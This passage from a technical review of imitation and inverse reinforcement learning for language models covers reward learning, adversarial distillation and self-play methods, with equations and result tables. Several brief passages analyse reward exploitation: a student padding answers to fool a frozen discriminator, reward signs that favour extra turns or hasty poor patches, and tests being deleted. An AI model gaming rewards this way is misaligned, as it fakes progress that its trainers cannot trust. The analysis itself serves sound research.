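This formula also implies that any policy that uses only answers the reference can give is optimal for some reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With no limits on the reward or the policy, the reward that best explains the demonstrations therefore leads to the same policy as SFT. Any advantage of IRL over SFT has to come from restricting the reward, for example to one that generalises better than the text does, or from how the student trains on it.

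*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a useful restriction on the reward. A reference model gives three answers equal probability, and the only demonstration shows the third. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If the reward must lie between 0 and $2\beta$, IRL gives the third answer about 79% and splits the remaining 21% between the other two. Keeping some probability on the other answers helps if they are reasonable, but does harm if one of them is bad, such as deleting the tests in a coding task.

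### Raising the expert's reward and lowering the student's

To learn a reward with adjustable weights $\phi$, the trainer makes the expert's answers as likely as possible under the best policy for that reward. The gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_e}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)]\Big)$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the best policy for the current reward. The second term comes from $Z$, which grows when any likely answer gets a higher reward. Each update therefore raises the reward on the expert's outputs and lowers it on the student's.

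In the two-answer example, the rewards start equal, so the student picks A half the time. The expert picks A 75% of the time, so the first update to A's reward is proportional to 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, and the first update to B's is proportional to −0.25. The updates stop when the student also picks A 75% of the time, at which point A's reward exceeds B's by $\beta \ln 3$.

Finding the best policy after every change to the reward would be too slow, so Li, Li and colleagues alternate between the two:

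1. Take some prompts with the expert's answers, and have the student answer them too.
2. Update the reward model to score the expert's answers higher and the student's lower.
3. Train the student on the new reward, with the KL penalty.
4. Repeat with the updated student.

Zeng and colleagues note that this closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model learns from people's choices between two answers. Here the expert's answer always counts as the preferred answer. Sun and van der Schaar proposed the idea for language models in 2024 as "alignment from demonstrations", for cases where a trainer has good examples but no human comparisons between answers.

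Contrasting demonstrations with the student's own answers seems to teach the student something that SFT misses. Li, Li and colleagues trained models on only the preferred answers from a dataset of human comparisons. On test prompts, the SFT model gave higher probability to the rejected answers than to the preferred ones, while the IRL models did the reverse.

Later experiments by Zeng and colleagues started from a 7B chat model that had already been through SFT. Its score on MT-Bench rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round of IRL and to 6.60 after two. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn conversations, without tools, graded out of 10. A related method called SPIN, which trains the student directly to prefer the expert's answers over its own without a separate reward model, reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29.

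### Learning without new attempts

Generating new attempts throughout training is expensive. Inverse soft Q-learning can avoid it by learning from the fixed demonstrations alone. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite its loss as SFT plus one extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

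Each action $a$ is now a single token, and $s'$ is the text after adding it. The value $v(s)$ estimates the total future reward from state $s$, plus a bonus for spreading probability over several tokens. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. When $\lambda$ is 0, only the SFT loss remains.

The expression inside the square is, up to scale, the reward that the student's probabilities and values imply for that token. The extra term keeps these implied rewards small and ties each token to the value of the text it leads to. It's called a temporal-difference term because it compares the values of successive states.

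The method doesn't need a second model to estimate these values. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits to probabilities. Wulfmeier and colleagues take $v(s)$ to be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 1. The first gets a probability of 73%, and the state has a value of 2.31. Logits of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities, and so the same SFT loss, but a value of 102.31. Inverse soft Q-learning uses the overall level of the logits to pass information from later tokens back to earlier ones.

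If the expert chose the first token, with a logit of 2, and the next state has a value of 0, the extra term is $\lambda \times 2^2 = 4\lambda$. The term would be zero if the next state had a value of 2 and $\gamma = 1$.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tried this on summarisation, translation and arithmetic word problems. Quality improved slightly, and diversity, measured by how little a model's outputs overlapped with one another, improved more. Adding a bonus for randomness to SFT also increased diversity, but with a greater loss of quality. SFT overfitted the smallest summarisation datasets, while inverse soft Q-learning didn't. Most of these experiments used T5 models with up to 3 billion weights, which were already old at the time, so the gains may not be the same size in current models.

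More varied attempts might help an agent that is later trained with reinforcement learning, because GRPO needs groups of attempts with different rewards. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not test this.

With the largest T5 model, an inverse soft Q-learning update took 1.36 seconds, modestly longer than the 1.03 seconds for SFT. Generating new samples would have added another 1.82 seconds. In a test with a smaller model, new samples increased diversity but barely improved quality. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a model writing an answer can't take back a wrong token. An agent can often undo a bad edit, so new samples might help it more. Without them, inverse soft Q-learning trains only on states from the expert's runs, as SFT does.

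The learned rewards also measured quality unevenly. With some of the student's own samples in the training data, their rank correlation with standard scores was 0.64 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for correct answers to arithmetic problems. The first two scores measure overlap with a reference text, so a reward could correlate with them by being higher for text that resembles the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the low correlation for arithmetic to only the final number counting. Likewise, only the final result counts in a software task judged solely by whether the patch passes.

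### A reward for each turn of an agent's run

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) tested IRL on a multi-turn agent in ALFWorld. The agent gets a goal, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and can use up to 30 text commands to achieve it. The method, InversePRM, learns a process reward, which scores every turn instead of only the finished run.

The learned score $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing as the current student would. The reward for a single turn is the difference between successive scores:

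$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the student's next action. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1 and that going to the shelf, picking up the mug and heating it each earn one point, with nothing afterwards. Their $Q$ scores are then 3, 2 and 1. Going to the shelf scores highest because it makes the other two steps possible.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the student and add its turns to a pool of negative examples, which also holds the turns of earlier versions. The expert's turns are the positive examples.
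2. For every example, have the current student choose the next action $a'$.
3. Train $Q$ so that $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ is close to 1 for the expert's turns and close to 0 for the student's.
4. Train the student to prefer actions with a higher $Q$, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous version.

The expert was an 8B model, and Choudhury collected 10,000 demonstrations from it. The student had 3 billion weights and had already been through SFT. For comparison, Choudhury trained the same student with a process reward based on whether its own runs succeeded, using 70,000 practice runs and no further demonstrations. These are the success rates on unfamiliar games:

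| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting student | 64.9% |
| SFT on the expert's demonstrations | 63.4% |
| InversePRM, one round | 82.8% |
| InversePRM, two rounds | 86.6% |
| Reward from real outcomes, one round | 73.9% |
| Reward from real outcomes, two rounds | 85.8% |
| Reward from real outcomes, three rounds | 88.1% |
| Expert | 91.0% |

InversePRM closed 84% of the gap that SFT left between the student and the expert. With 134 test games, the remaining 4.4 points amount to six games, too few to be sure that the student is still worse than the expert overall. The student did much worse on tasks with two objects to find and put away, where it succeeded 64.7% of the time and the expert 94.1%.

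Choudhury attributes the advantage over SFT to covariate shift, since the InversePRM student practises in the states it reaches. This is plausible, but any method that lets the student practise could have the same benefit. The student trained with rewards from real outcomes nearly matched the InversePRM student after two rounds and did slightly better after three. The demonstrations therefore seem to have reduced the practice needed more than they raised the final score. Inferring a reward from demonstrations would still be very valuable for a task with no way to tell whether a run succeeded. A comparison with DAgger or on-policy distillation would show whether learning a reward is worth the extra work when the expert is still available.

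InversePRM also counts every student turn as a negative example, even in runs that succeed. In the bug-fixing example, the reward model would learn to penalise the student's print statements even when they lead to a working fix. It could also learn to recognise the student's wording, since each action includes the agent's written reasoning. Training used no real outcomes, but Choudhury selected the best version of the student on a validation set, presumably by checking whether its runs succeeded.

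More recent work on inferring rewards has mostly studied tasks closer to single answers. *rePIRL* (2026) learns process rewards for reasoning from expert trajectories alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) includes a small experiment with arithmetic tools, but the model writes the whole list of tool calls at once. The main evidence for agents therefore still comes from ALFWorld, whose short commands and fixed set of household goals are very different from work in an unfamiliar code repository.

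### Rewards for reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar) introduces R-AIRL, which is designed to keep the reward model from simply recognising the expert's style. Its positive examples are the expert's solutions and any student solutions that reach the same final answer. Its negative examples are student solutions that reach a different answer and copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate errors. In arithmetic, an error might be a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus. Because both sets include text written by the expert and by the student, style is a less reliable way to tell them apart.

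The reward model estimates the probability $D$ that a token belongs to a positive example, and the token's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. A probability of 50% gives a reward of 0, and 90% gives 2.2. Fanconi and colleagues compare three versions, which score only the last token (sparse), every 15th token, or every token (dense). The student then trains with GRPO on its own solutions.

They tested R-AIRL on school arithmetic (GSM8K), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). The last column gives the results of ordinary reinforcement learning with a verifier. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

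| Task | Student | SFT | Sparse | Every 15th token | Dense | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
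| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine settings, whether we count its best version or only the sparse one. The gains are about 14 to 16 points on GSM8K but at most 2.5 points elsewhere, where each score has a margin of error of around 2 points. People wrote the GSM8K demonstrations, and the student models had already been instruction-tuned. Copying the human solutions may have made the models worse at arithmetic, in which case SFT was an easy baseline to beat.

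Dense rewards were less stable, and one student fell to 38.4% on GSM8K. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's errors on individual tokens. But their training method averages all the token rewards in a solution and gives every token the same advantage, so the student gets the noise of dense rewards without learning which step was wrong. These results therefore aren't evidence against process rewards in general.

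### Does R-AIRL need a verifier?

R-AIRL compares the student's answers with the expert's, which is almost the same as verifying them whenever the expert is right. On GSM8K, an ordinary verifier would also check whether the student's final number matches the expert's. Fanconi and colleagues present the method as working without a verifier because nothing checks the student's answers against an outside source of truth.

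Most of the useful signal comes from this comparison. In a test on GSM8K with a 3B student, accuracy was 31% when the reward model learned only to tell expert from student, and 56% when the comparison was added. Adding the deliberate errors left accuracy at 56% but made the reward better at choosing among several solutions. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 with the comparison, and to 0.54 with the deliberate errors as well.

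Fanconi and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to keep by its accuracy on validation questions, so correct answers influenced the results a second time. A trainer who has the expert's answers could use them directly as the reward. The verifier column suggests that this would have worked better on these tasks, since reinforcement learning with a verifier beat the best version of R-AIRL in all nine settings, by 1.2 to 5.2 points.

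So R-AIRL needs no verifier beyond the demonstrations, but it needs tasks where two answers are easy to compare. Fixing the date-library bug isn't such a task, because the bug has several good fixes. The obvious way to check a patch is to run the tests, but a trainer with a good test suite would already have a verifier.

### Using the reward after training

A learned reward can still be useful when the correct answer is unknown, because it can score new attempts. In ALFWorld, Choudhury had the student propose several actions on each turn and carried out the one with the highest $Q$. For the student after one round of training, choosing among up to 32 proposals raised the success rate from 82.8% to 88.0%. The untrained student improved less, from 64.9% to 69.0%, presumably because its proposals included a good action less often. The agent carries out only one action per turn, so this takes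 far fewer steps in the environment than running the whole task 32 times.

With R-AIRL, the student writes 16 solutions and the reward model picks one. This selection improved accuracy in 26 of 27 combinations of student, task and reward type. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the student whose training had gone badly wrong. Its accuracy rose from 38.4% to 55.7%, still well below the 70.1% from SFT. The three students trained with sparse rewards on GSM8K started between 80.6% and 90.4% and gained 1.5 to 3 points. Taking the most common answer needs no reward model and gets better as the number of solutions grows. Weighting each solution's vote by its reward worked best overall.

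These reward models also worked on other students and tasks. Fanconi and colleagues used six of them to choose among solutions from a Qwen2.5-7B model that had been through SFT. The six had been trained with two other students on the three tasks. Results improved for all 18 combinations of reward model and task, by up to 13 points. This is better evidence of a reusable reward than the training results, because a reward fitted only to one student's habits shouldn't help another.

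The dense rewards can also help locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K solutions, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward from one token to the next. This drop was within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, against about 12% by chance. Their headline figure of 86.1% comes from the version that scores every 15th token, where chance would give 56%.

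For an agent, this could show which turn of a failed run to examine first. But the reward models were tested on the same kinds of error they had trained on, changed numbers and flipped operators. Fanconi and colleagues give examples but no success rate for mistakes that students made themselves. A coding agent's worst mistake may be a sensible-looking edit to the wrong file, which is harder to spot than a flipped operator.

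## How does adversarial imitation train one language model against another?

Adversarial imitation rewards the student for outputs that a discriminator can't tell from the expert's. It needs only the expert's text, so the expert can be a closed model. On chat questions, it has usually beaten supervised fine-tuning by one or two points out of 100. There is little evidence on multi-turn agents, and most of it is discouraging. In one test from November 2026, the method closed about a tenth of the gap to the expert.

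### The original algorithm

Ho and Ermon designed GAIL for simulated robots. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the student in the environment and record every state it reaches and every action it takes.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these state–action pairs from the pairs in the expert's demonstrations.
3. Score the student's pairs with the discriminator, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring actions more likely.
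4. Return to step 1 with the updated student.

Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, where a high $D$ means the student.) The discriminator minimizes

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

If a pair makes up a share $p_{\text{expert}}$ of the expert's data and $p_{\text{student}}$ of the student's, it adds $-p_{\text{expert}} \log D - p_{\text{student}} \log(1-D)$ to the loss. This is smallest when $p_{\text{expert}}/D = p_{\text{student}}/(1-D)$, so the ideal discriminator is

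$$D^* = \frac{p_{\text{expert}}}{p_{\text{expert}} + p_{\text{student}}}$$

In a toy task, running the failing test might make up 0.4 of the expert's pairs and 0.1 of the student's. Then $D^* = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, and the student learns to run the test more often. Once its share also reaches 0.4, $D^*$ falls to 0.5. When $D^*$ is 0.5 for every pair, the discriminator can do no better than chance at telling the student from the expert.

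The ideal discriminator also gives the ratio between the two shares, because $D^*/(1-D^*) = p_{\text{expert}}/p_{\text{student}}$, which is 4 here. For single answers to the same prompt, the logarithm of this ratio is $\log \pi_e - \log \pi_\theta$, the score that on-policy distillation calculates from the expert's probabilities. So a good enough discriminator can estimate that score from samples alone.

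In a multi-turn task, the ratio also depends on how often the expert and the student reach each state. An action that leads back to states the expert visits can therefore earn a reward later, which is how GAIL addresses covariate shift without expert corrections. But the student has to find such actions by trial and error, whereas in DAgger the expert provides them as labels.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL used few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as training the expert on the true reward had taken. Ho and Ermon suggested reducing this by starting from a cloned student, as language model methods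 now do.

### Turning a probability into a reward

The trainer still has to convert $D$ into a reward. Four common choices, with natural logarithms, are:

| Reward | $D = 0.2$ | $D = 0.8$ | $D = 0.99$ | $D = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| $\log D$ | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| $-\log(1-D)$, used in GAIL | 0.22 | 1.61 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| $\log(D/(1-D))$ | −1.39 | 1.39 | 4.60 | 6.91 |

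The last reward is the log ratio from before, so in theory it's the most informative, but it has no upper or lower limit. It rises by 2.3 between $D = 0.99$ and $D = 0.999$, although the discriminator has barely changed its estimate. A neural network can't estimate probabilities that precisely from a few thousand examples, and one more discriminator update could easily move $D$ that far. The student's reward for the same action then fluctuates widely, and a few actions with extreme scores dominate each of the student's updates.

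Using $D$ itself as the reward avoids the jumps, but the reward is almost the same when $D$ is 0.01 as when it is 0.001. A student whose outputs all look obviously wrong would therefore get little guidance on which are least bad. $\log D$ separates those two values, but it has no lower limit.

GRPO removes part of the problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight attempts, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, however extreme the reward. But GRPO can't correct a wrong ranking, and when the rewards are nearly equal, it magnifies differences that may be noise.

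The reward's sign also matters when an agent decides how long a run lasts. $-\log(1-D)$ is positive, so every extra turn adds to the total. Fifty clumsy turns at $D = 0.2$ would total 11.2, more than the 8.0 for five good turns at $D = 0.8$. $\log D$ is negative, so an agent could raise its total by submitting a poor patch immediately. With $\log(D/(1-D))$, the five good turns total 6.9 and the fifty clumsy ones total $-69$.

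*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* describes a search in which a language model combined and modified existing reward formulas. The search kept the formulas that brought the student's runs closest to the expert's. The best formula it found beat the standard ones on simulated control tasks and simple games that weren't part of the search.

### Early versions for text

SeqGAN (2017) applied adversarial training to text. It trained the generator with reinforcement learning because the discriminator's gradient can't pass back through a sampled word. TextGAIL later applied GAIL's approach to pretrained language models. *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) uses an adversarial method to match the values of the expert's actions rather than their probabilities. Two recent methods for reasoning problems, RARO and RAL, also train a student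 against a critic.

### Distilling a closed model

Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues (2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Their expert was GPT-5-Chat, which returned only text. They collected its answers to 200,000 chat prompts and trained five student models ranging from 3 to 14 billion weights.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that turns the last token's internal representation into a single score. For prompt $x$, expert answer $y_e$ and student answer $y_s$, it minimizes

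$$-\log \sigma\big(D(x, y_e) - D(x, y_s)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function used in InversePRM and $D$ is now a score that can take any value. The loss depends only on which answer scores higher and by how much, so the discriminator doesn't have to judge whether an answer would look like the expert's on any prompt. With 3B models, this comparison loss gave a test score of 48.9, against 47.9 for GAIL's loss.

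Training has two stages. The first is one pass through the data, in which the student learns from the expert's answers by SFT and the discriminator learns to compare the two models' answers. The second is two adversarial passes, in which the student writes eight answers to each prompt, GRPO updates the student using the discriminator's scores as rewards, and the discriminator trains on the new answers. For the 14B student, this took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

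GPT-4o graded the results against its own answers, on a scale where 50 means a tie. These are the scores on 500 held-out prompts, with average answer lengths in tokens:

| Model | Before | SFT | GAD | Length after SFT | Length after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
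| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 with an average of 329 tokens, so by this measure the 14B student caught up with its expert. But the student started only 1.7 points behind, and a 14B model from 2024 is presumably further behind GPT-5-Chat than that on difficult work. This suggests the test doesn't separate strong models from weak ones very well.

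The GAD students also wrote answers 13–33% longer than the expert's, while the SFT students roughly matched its length. Model judges often score longer answers higher, so length could explain part of the gain. Ye and colleagues chose checkpoints by their GPT-4o score, excluding those with unacceptable lengths. In their human evaluation, people preferred GAD more than half the time in nearly every comparison with SFT and the original model. The gain is therefore unlikely to come only from GPT-4o's scoring biases, though people can prefer longer answers too.

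GAD's measured gain over SFT depends on which model is the judge. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) reran GAD on the Qwen 7B and Llama 8B students in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, using three other models as judges. GAD beat SFT by 0.1 to 2.4 points, averaged over four sets of prompts.

When a student can't represent its expert's distribution, GAD should have the same advantage as on-policy distillation. In theory, the ideal score for its comparison loss is $\log(\pi_e/\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant for each prompt, which GRPO subtracts. Maximising that score minimises reverse KL. Ye and colleagues saw the effect in a toy experiment where the expert's distribution had several peaks and the student's could have only one. SFT spread the student across all the peaks, while GAD moved it onto one it could reach. In the chat experiments, the SFT student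 shared more short phrases with the expert than the GAD student did, but scored lower.

### Playing against an earlier version

In each round of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the current model $\pi_k$ answers the training prompts. The next model then learns to prefer the expert's answer $y$ to the old model's answer $y'$, by maximising

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_k(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

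Each term inside the brackets is an implied reward, the same quantity that IRL infers from an expert's probabilities. If $\beta = 1$ and the new model doubles the probability of the expert's answer and halves that of the old model's answer, the difference in reward is $\log 4$. The sigmoid then gives 0.8, which is the new model's implied probability that the first answer is the expert's, so the same network acts as both student and discriminator.

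Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, work out this connection. They show that if each round finds the exact optimum and $\beta \geq 1$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_e \,\|\, \pi_{k+1}) \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)\mathrm{KL}(\pi_e \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

With $\beta = 2$, the divergence at least halves every round. The process ends with a copy of the expert, so self-play of this kind can't improve the model beyond the demonstrations. The proof assumes that the student can represent the expert, and treats each answer as a single decision.

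In practice, SPIN has no limit on the implied reward, so the model can keep improving its objective by making its old answers less and less likely, including any that were as good as the expert's. This may be why SPIN's score collapsed in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues.

Li, Zhang and colleagues propose a fix called SPIF, which gives the implied reward a target. With $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_k)$, it minimizes

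$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[(r - 0.5)^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old model}}\big[(r + 0.5)^2\big]$$

plus a small penalty for moving away from the previous model. Going past a target now increases the loss. SPIN's gradients started near $10^4$ and collapsed to about $10^{-4}$, while SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100.

However, much of SPIF's stability may come from its small $\beta$ rather than its targets. Li, Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, so a reward of 0.5 requires $\log(\pi/\pi_k)$ to reach 500. For a 256-token answer, tokens would have to become about seven times as likely on average, which is impossible if the model already gives most of them a probability above one in seven.

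They trained on 50,000 chat examples and tested on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. These are the averages after three rounds:

| Student | Before | SFT | SPIN | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2% | 64.3% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9% | 73.3% | 73.4% | 74.0% |

SPIN did about as well as SFT, and SPIF beat SFT by 0.7 to 1.8 points. On GSM8K, SPIF raised the 4B model to 88.6%, compared with 85.7% for SFT. A longer run with the 4B model stopped improving after the third round, as the theory predicts for a method that only imitates. But multiple-choice questions measure imitation only indirectly, because they don't show whether the model's answers have become more like the expert's.

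### How training goes wrong

A common failure occurs when the discriminator becomes too accurate early in training. If it can easily identify every student answer, it gives them all low scores, and the differences between those scores carry little information about quality. In the training curves, discriminator accuracy is near 100% within a few updates while the student's success rate stays flat.

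Zhu and Wang (2026) saw this in *TAD* when they trained a 7B model to control a simulated robot arm from recorded expert runs. The discriminator reached 99.8% accuracy, but the student succeeded in 25.4% of runs, slightly below its initial 26.2%. In GAD, the initial SFT stage reduces the risk by bringing the student closer to the expert. Skipping SFT for the student lowered the 7B model's score from 50.8 to 49.7. Skipping early training for the discriminator lowered it to 49.0, no better than SFT alone, because the discriminator was then too weak to give useful scores. A larger discriminator didn't help either.

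The discriminator's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether the student is improving. In Ma and colleagues' rerun of GAD, the discriminator picked out the expert's answer 89% of the time on average, yet the student improved. High accuracy does no harm if the discriminator's scores still rank the student's own answers sensibly.

A moderate accuracy can be just as misleading. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested GAIL on a physical table-top game. The student played badly, even though discriminator accuracy stayed at 55–60% with a loss of about 0.68. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69, so these figures could have meant that the student had almost matched the expert. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, but the student hadn't learned to act on this.

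Zhu and Wang had similar trouble after weakening their discriminator. Its accuracy settled at 70–80%, but the student still didn't improve. Success reached 68.8% only when they raised the student's learning rate, using a discriminator recipe that had achieved nothing at a lower rate. In another run they replaced the rewards with random noise, and the success rate during training still peaked at 42%. A peak in a noisy training curve is therefore weak evidence of learning, and confirming that the student has learned requires a separate evaluation.

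The discriminator may also rely on superficial cues, such as length or style. Ye and colleagues trained one on a fixed set of student answers, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 updates, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, around four times the expert's average. When this happens, the training curves show reward and length rising without a matching rise in an independent score. GAD keeps training the discriminator on the student's new answers, so it soon learns to classify overlong answers as the student's and stops rewarding them. These runs stayed stable for thousands of updates, although the student's answers still ended up longer than the expert's.

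Continued training creates a different risk, because the discriminator can lose its ability to detect the student's earlier faults. If the student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, the discriminator's new examples from the student are all refusals. After enough updates, it may no longer penalise invented facts, so the student can return to them.

Forgetting can also cause oscillation. If the expert uses two fixes equally often and the student uses the first 90% of the time, an ideal discriminator gives the first fix a reward of $\log(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$ and the second $\log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$. If the next update is too large, the student may switch to using the second fix 90% of the time. The rewards then reverse, and the student may switch back. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list difficulty with varied expert behaviour as a general weakness of GAIL.

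Ma and colleagues reduce both problems by keeping the student's earlier answers. Half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, while the student still trains only on its new answers. In the example, mixing answers from before and after the switch gives equal shares of the two fixes, so neither gets a higher reward and the student isn't pushed back. But the reward also doesn't correct the student's new imbalance until the old answers leave the pool.

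With the pool, scores were on average 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD's, depending on the student and the judge. They were higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though these combinations share prompts and aren't independent. Ma and colleagues also tracked how often the discriminator rated the expert's answer higher than the student's latest one. In one pair of runs with 748 updates each, this accuracy dropped below 50% six times with GAD and once with the pool. Such a dip means the student has just changed in a way the discriminator hasn't yet adapted to.

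### Multi-turn agents

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, tested GAD on agents that use tools over many steps. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on shopping, coding, research, general and visual tasks, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the expert, and evaluated it on 640 tasks:

| Training | Average score | Coding | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 27.3% | – |
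| GAD without SFT first | 15.5% | 18.8% | Negative |
| GAD after SFT | 48.9% | 22.7% | 10% |
| Best of the other text-only methods they compared | 51.2% | 24.2% | 17% |
| Reinforcement learning on the task reward | 54.2% | 32.0% | 25% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 59.8% | 36.7% | 41% |
| Expert | 80.7% | 78.1% | 100% |

Without SFT before GAD, the student's success on shopping tasks fell from 77.3% to zero. With SFT first, the student's overall score rose by 3.6 points, which could be chance, and its coding score fell. There is no score for SFT alone, so it is unclear how much GAD itself added. GAD was a baseline in a paper about a competing method, so more tuning might have improved its results.

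Other ways of learning from the expert's text weren't much better. The student scored 47.2% when trained on the expert's continuations of its unfinished runs, an approach that resembles on-policy expert corrections. In Luo and colleagues' own method, the student can ask the expert for advice during practice. A copy of the student that can see a successful advised run then scores the student's unaided attempts token by token. This method also uses the task reward, so its lead over GAD doesn't come only from better imitation.

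Long runs make it too easy for the discriminator to tell the student from the expert, even when the student is close to the expert on every turn. The ideal discriminator uses the log ratio of a run's probability under the expert to its probability under the student. The environment's probabilities cancel, so this is the sum of the log ratios for the run's actions. If the student's actions average −0.1 per turn, the odds that a typical one came from the student are only about 1.1 to 1. Over 50 turns the total is −5, and the odds that the run came from the student are 148 to 1.

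A single score for the whole run also doesn't identify which turn distinguished the student from the expert. Luo and colleagues suggest this as one reason for GAD's weak result. Scoring each turn separately would help, but the discriminator sees the history as well as the action. Once the student has broken a file that the expert never breaks, the discriminator can recognise the student from the history alone, and may score a sensible repair as low as another mistake. Tool calls also add superficial cues, such as how a model formats its commands. Every discriminator update needs new runs, each with dozens of tool calls in a live environment.

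Zhu and Wang's robot experiment avoided several of these problems. Their later discriminators received only the positions of the arm's eight joints, which carry no writing style. Their best student completed the task at some point in 76.6% of runs, up from 26.2%, while the expert managed 93.8%. On-policy distillation with the expert's probabilities reached 81.6% using a fifth as many practice runs. One drawback of the limited input was that the discriminator had no information about the object. In one run, the student put the object on the plate and then took it off again.

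InversePRM can be counted as adversarial because it learns to tell the expert's turns from the student's. If it is, its ALFWorld result is arguably still the best from adversarial imitation for a language model agent. It starts from an SFT student and scores each turn separately. ALFWorld tasks are short runs of simple commands, which give the discriminator less information for telling the two apart than a software repair would.

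## Can a model learn to reason from expert answers alone?

Models can learn to reason from expert answers alone on some single-turn tasks. Small models trained this way have learned to multiply large numbers and solve arithmetic puzzles about as well as models trained with a verifier. The results are harder to interpret for open-ended writing, which has no verifier and is where such methods would be most useful.

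### What bare answers leave out

Experts often leave only their answers, such as the accepted patch for the date bug. SFT on these answers trains the student to skip the steps that lead to them, which can fail almost completely on tasks that need those steps.

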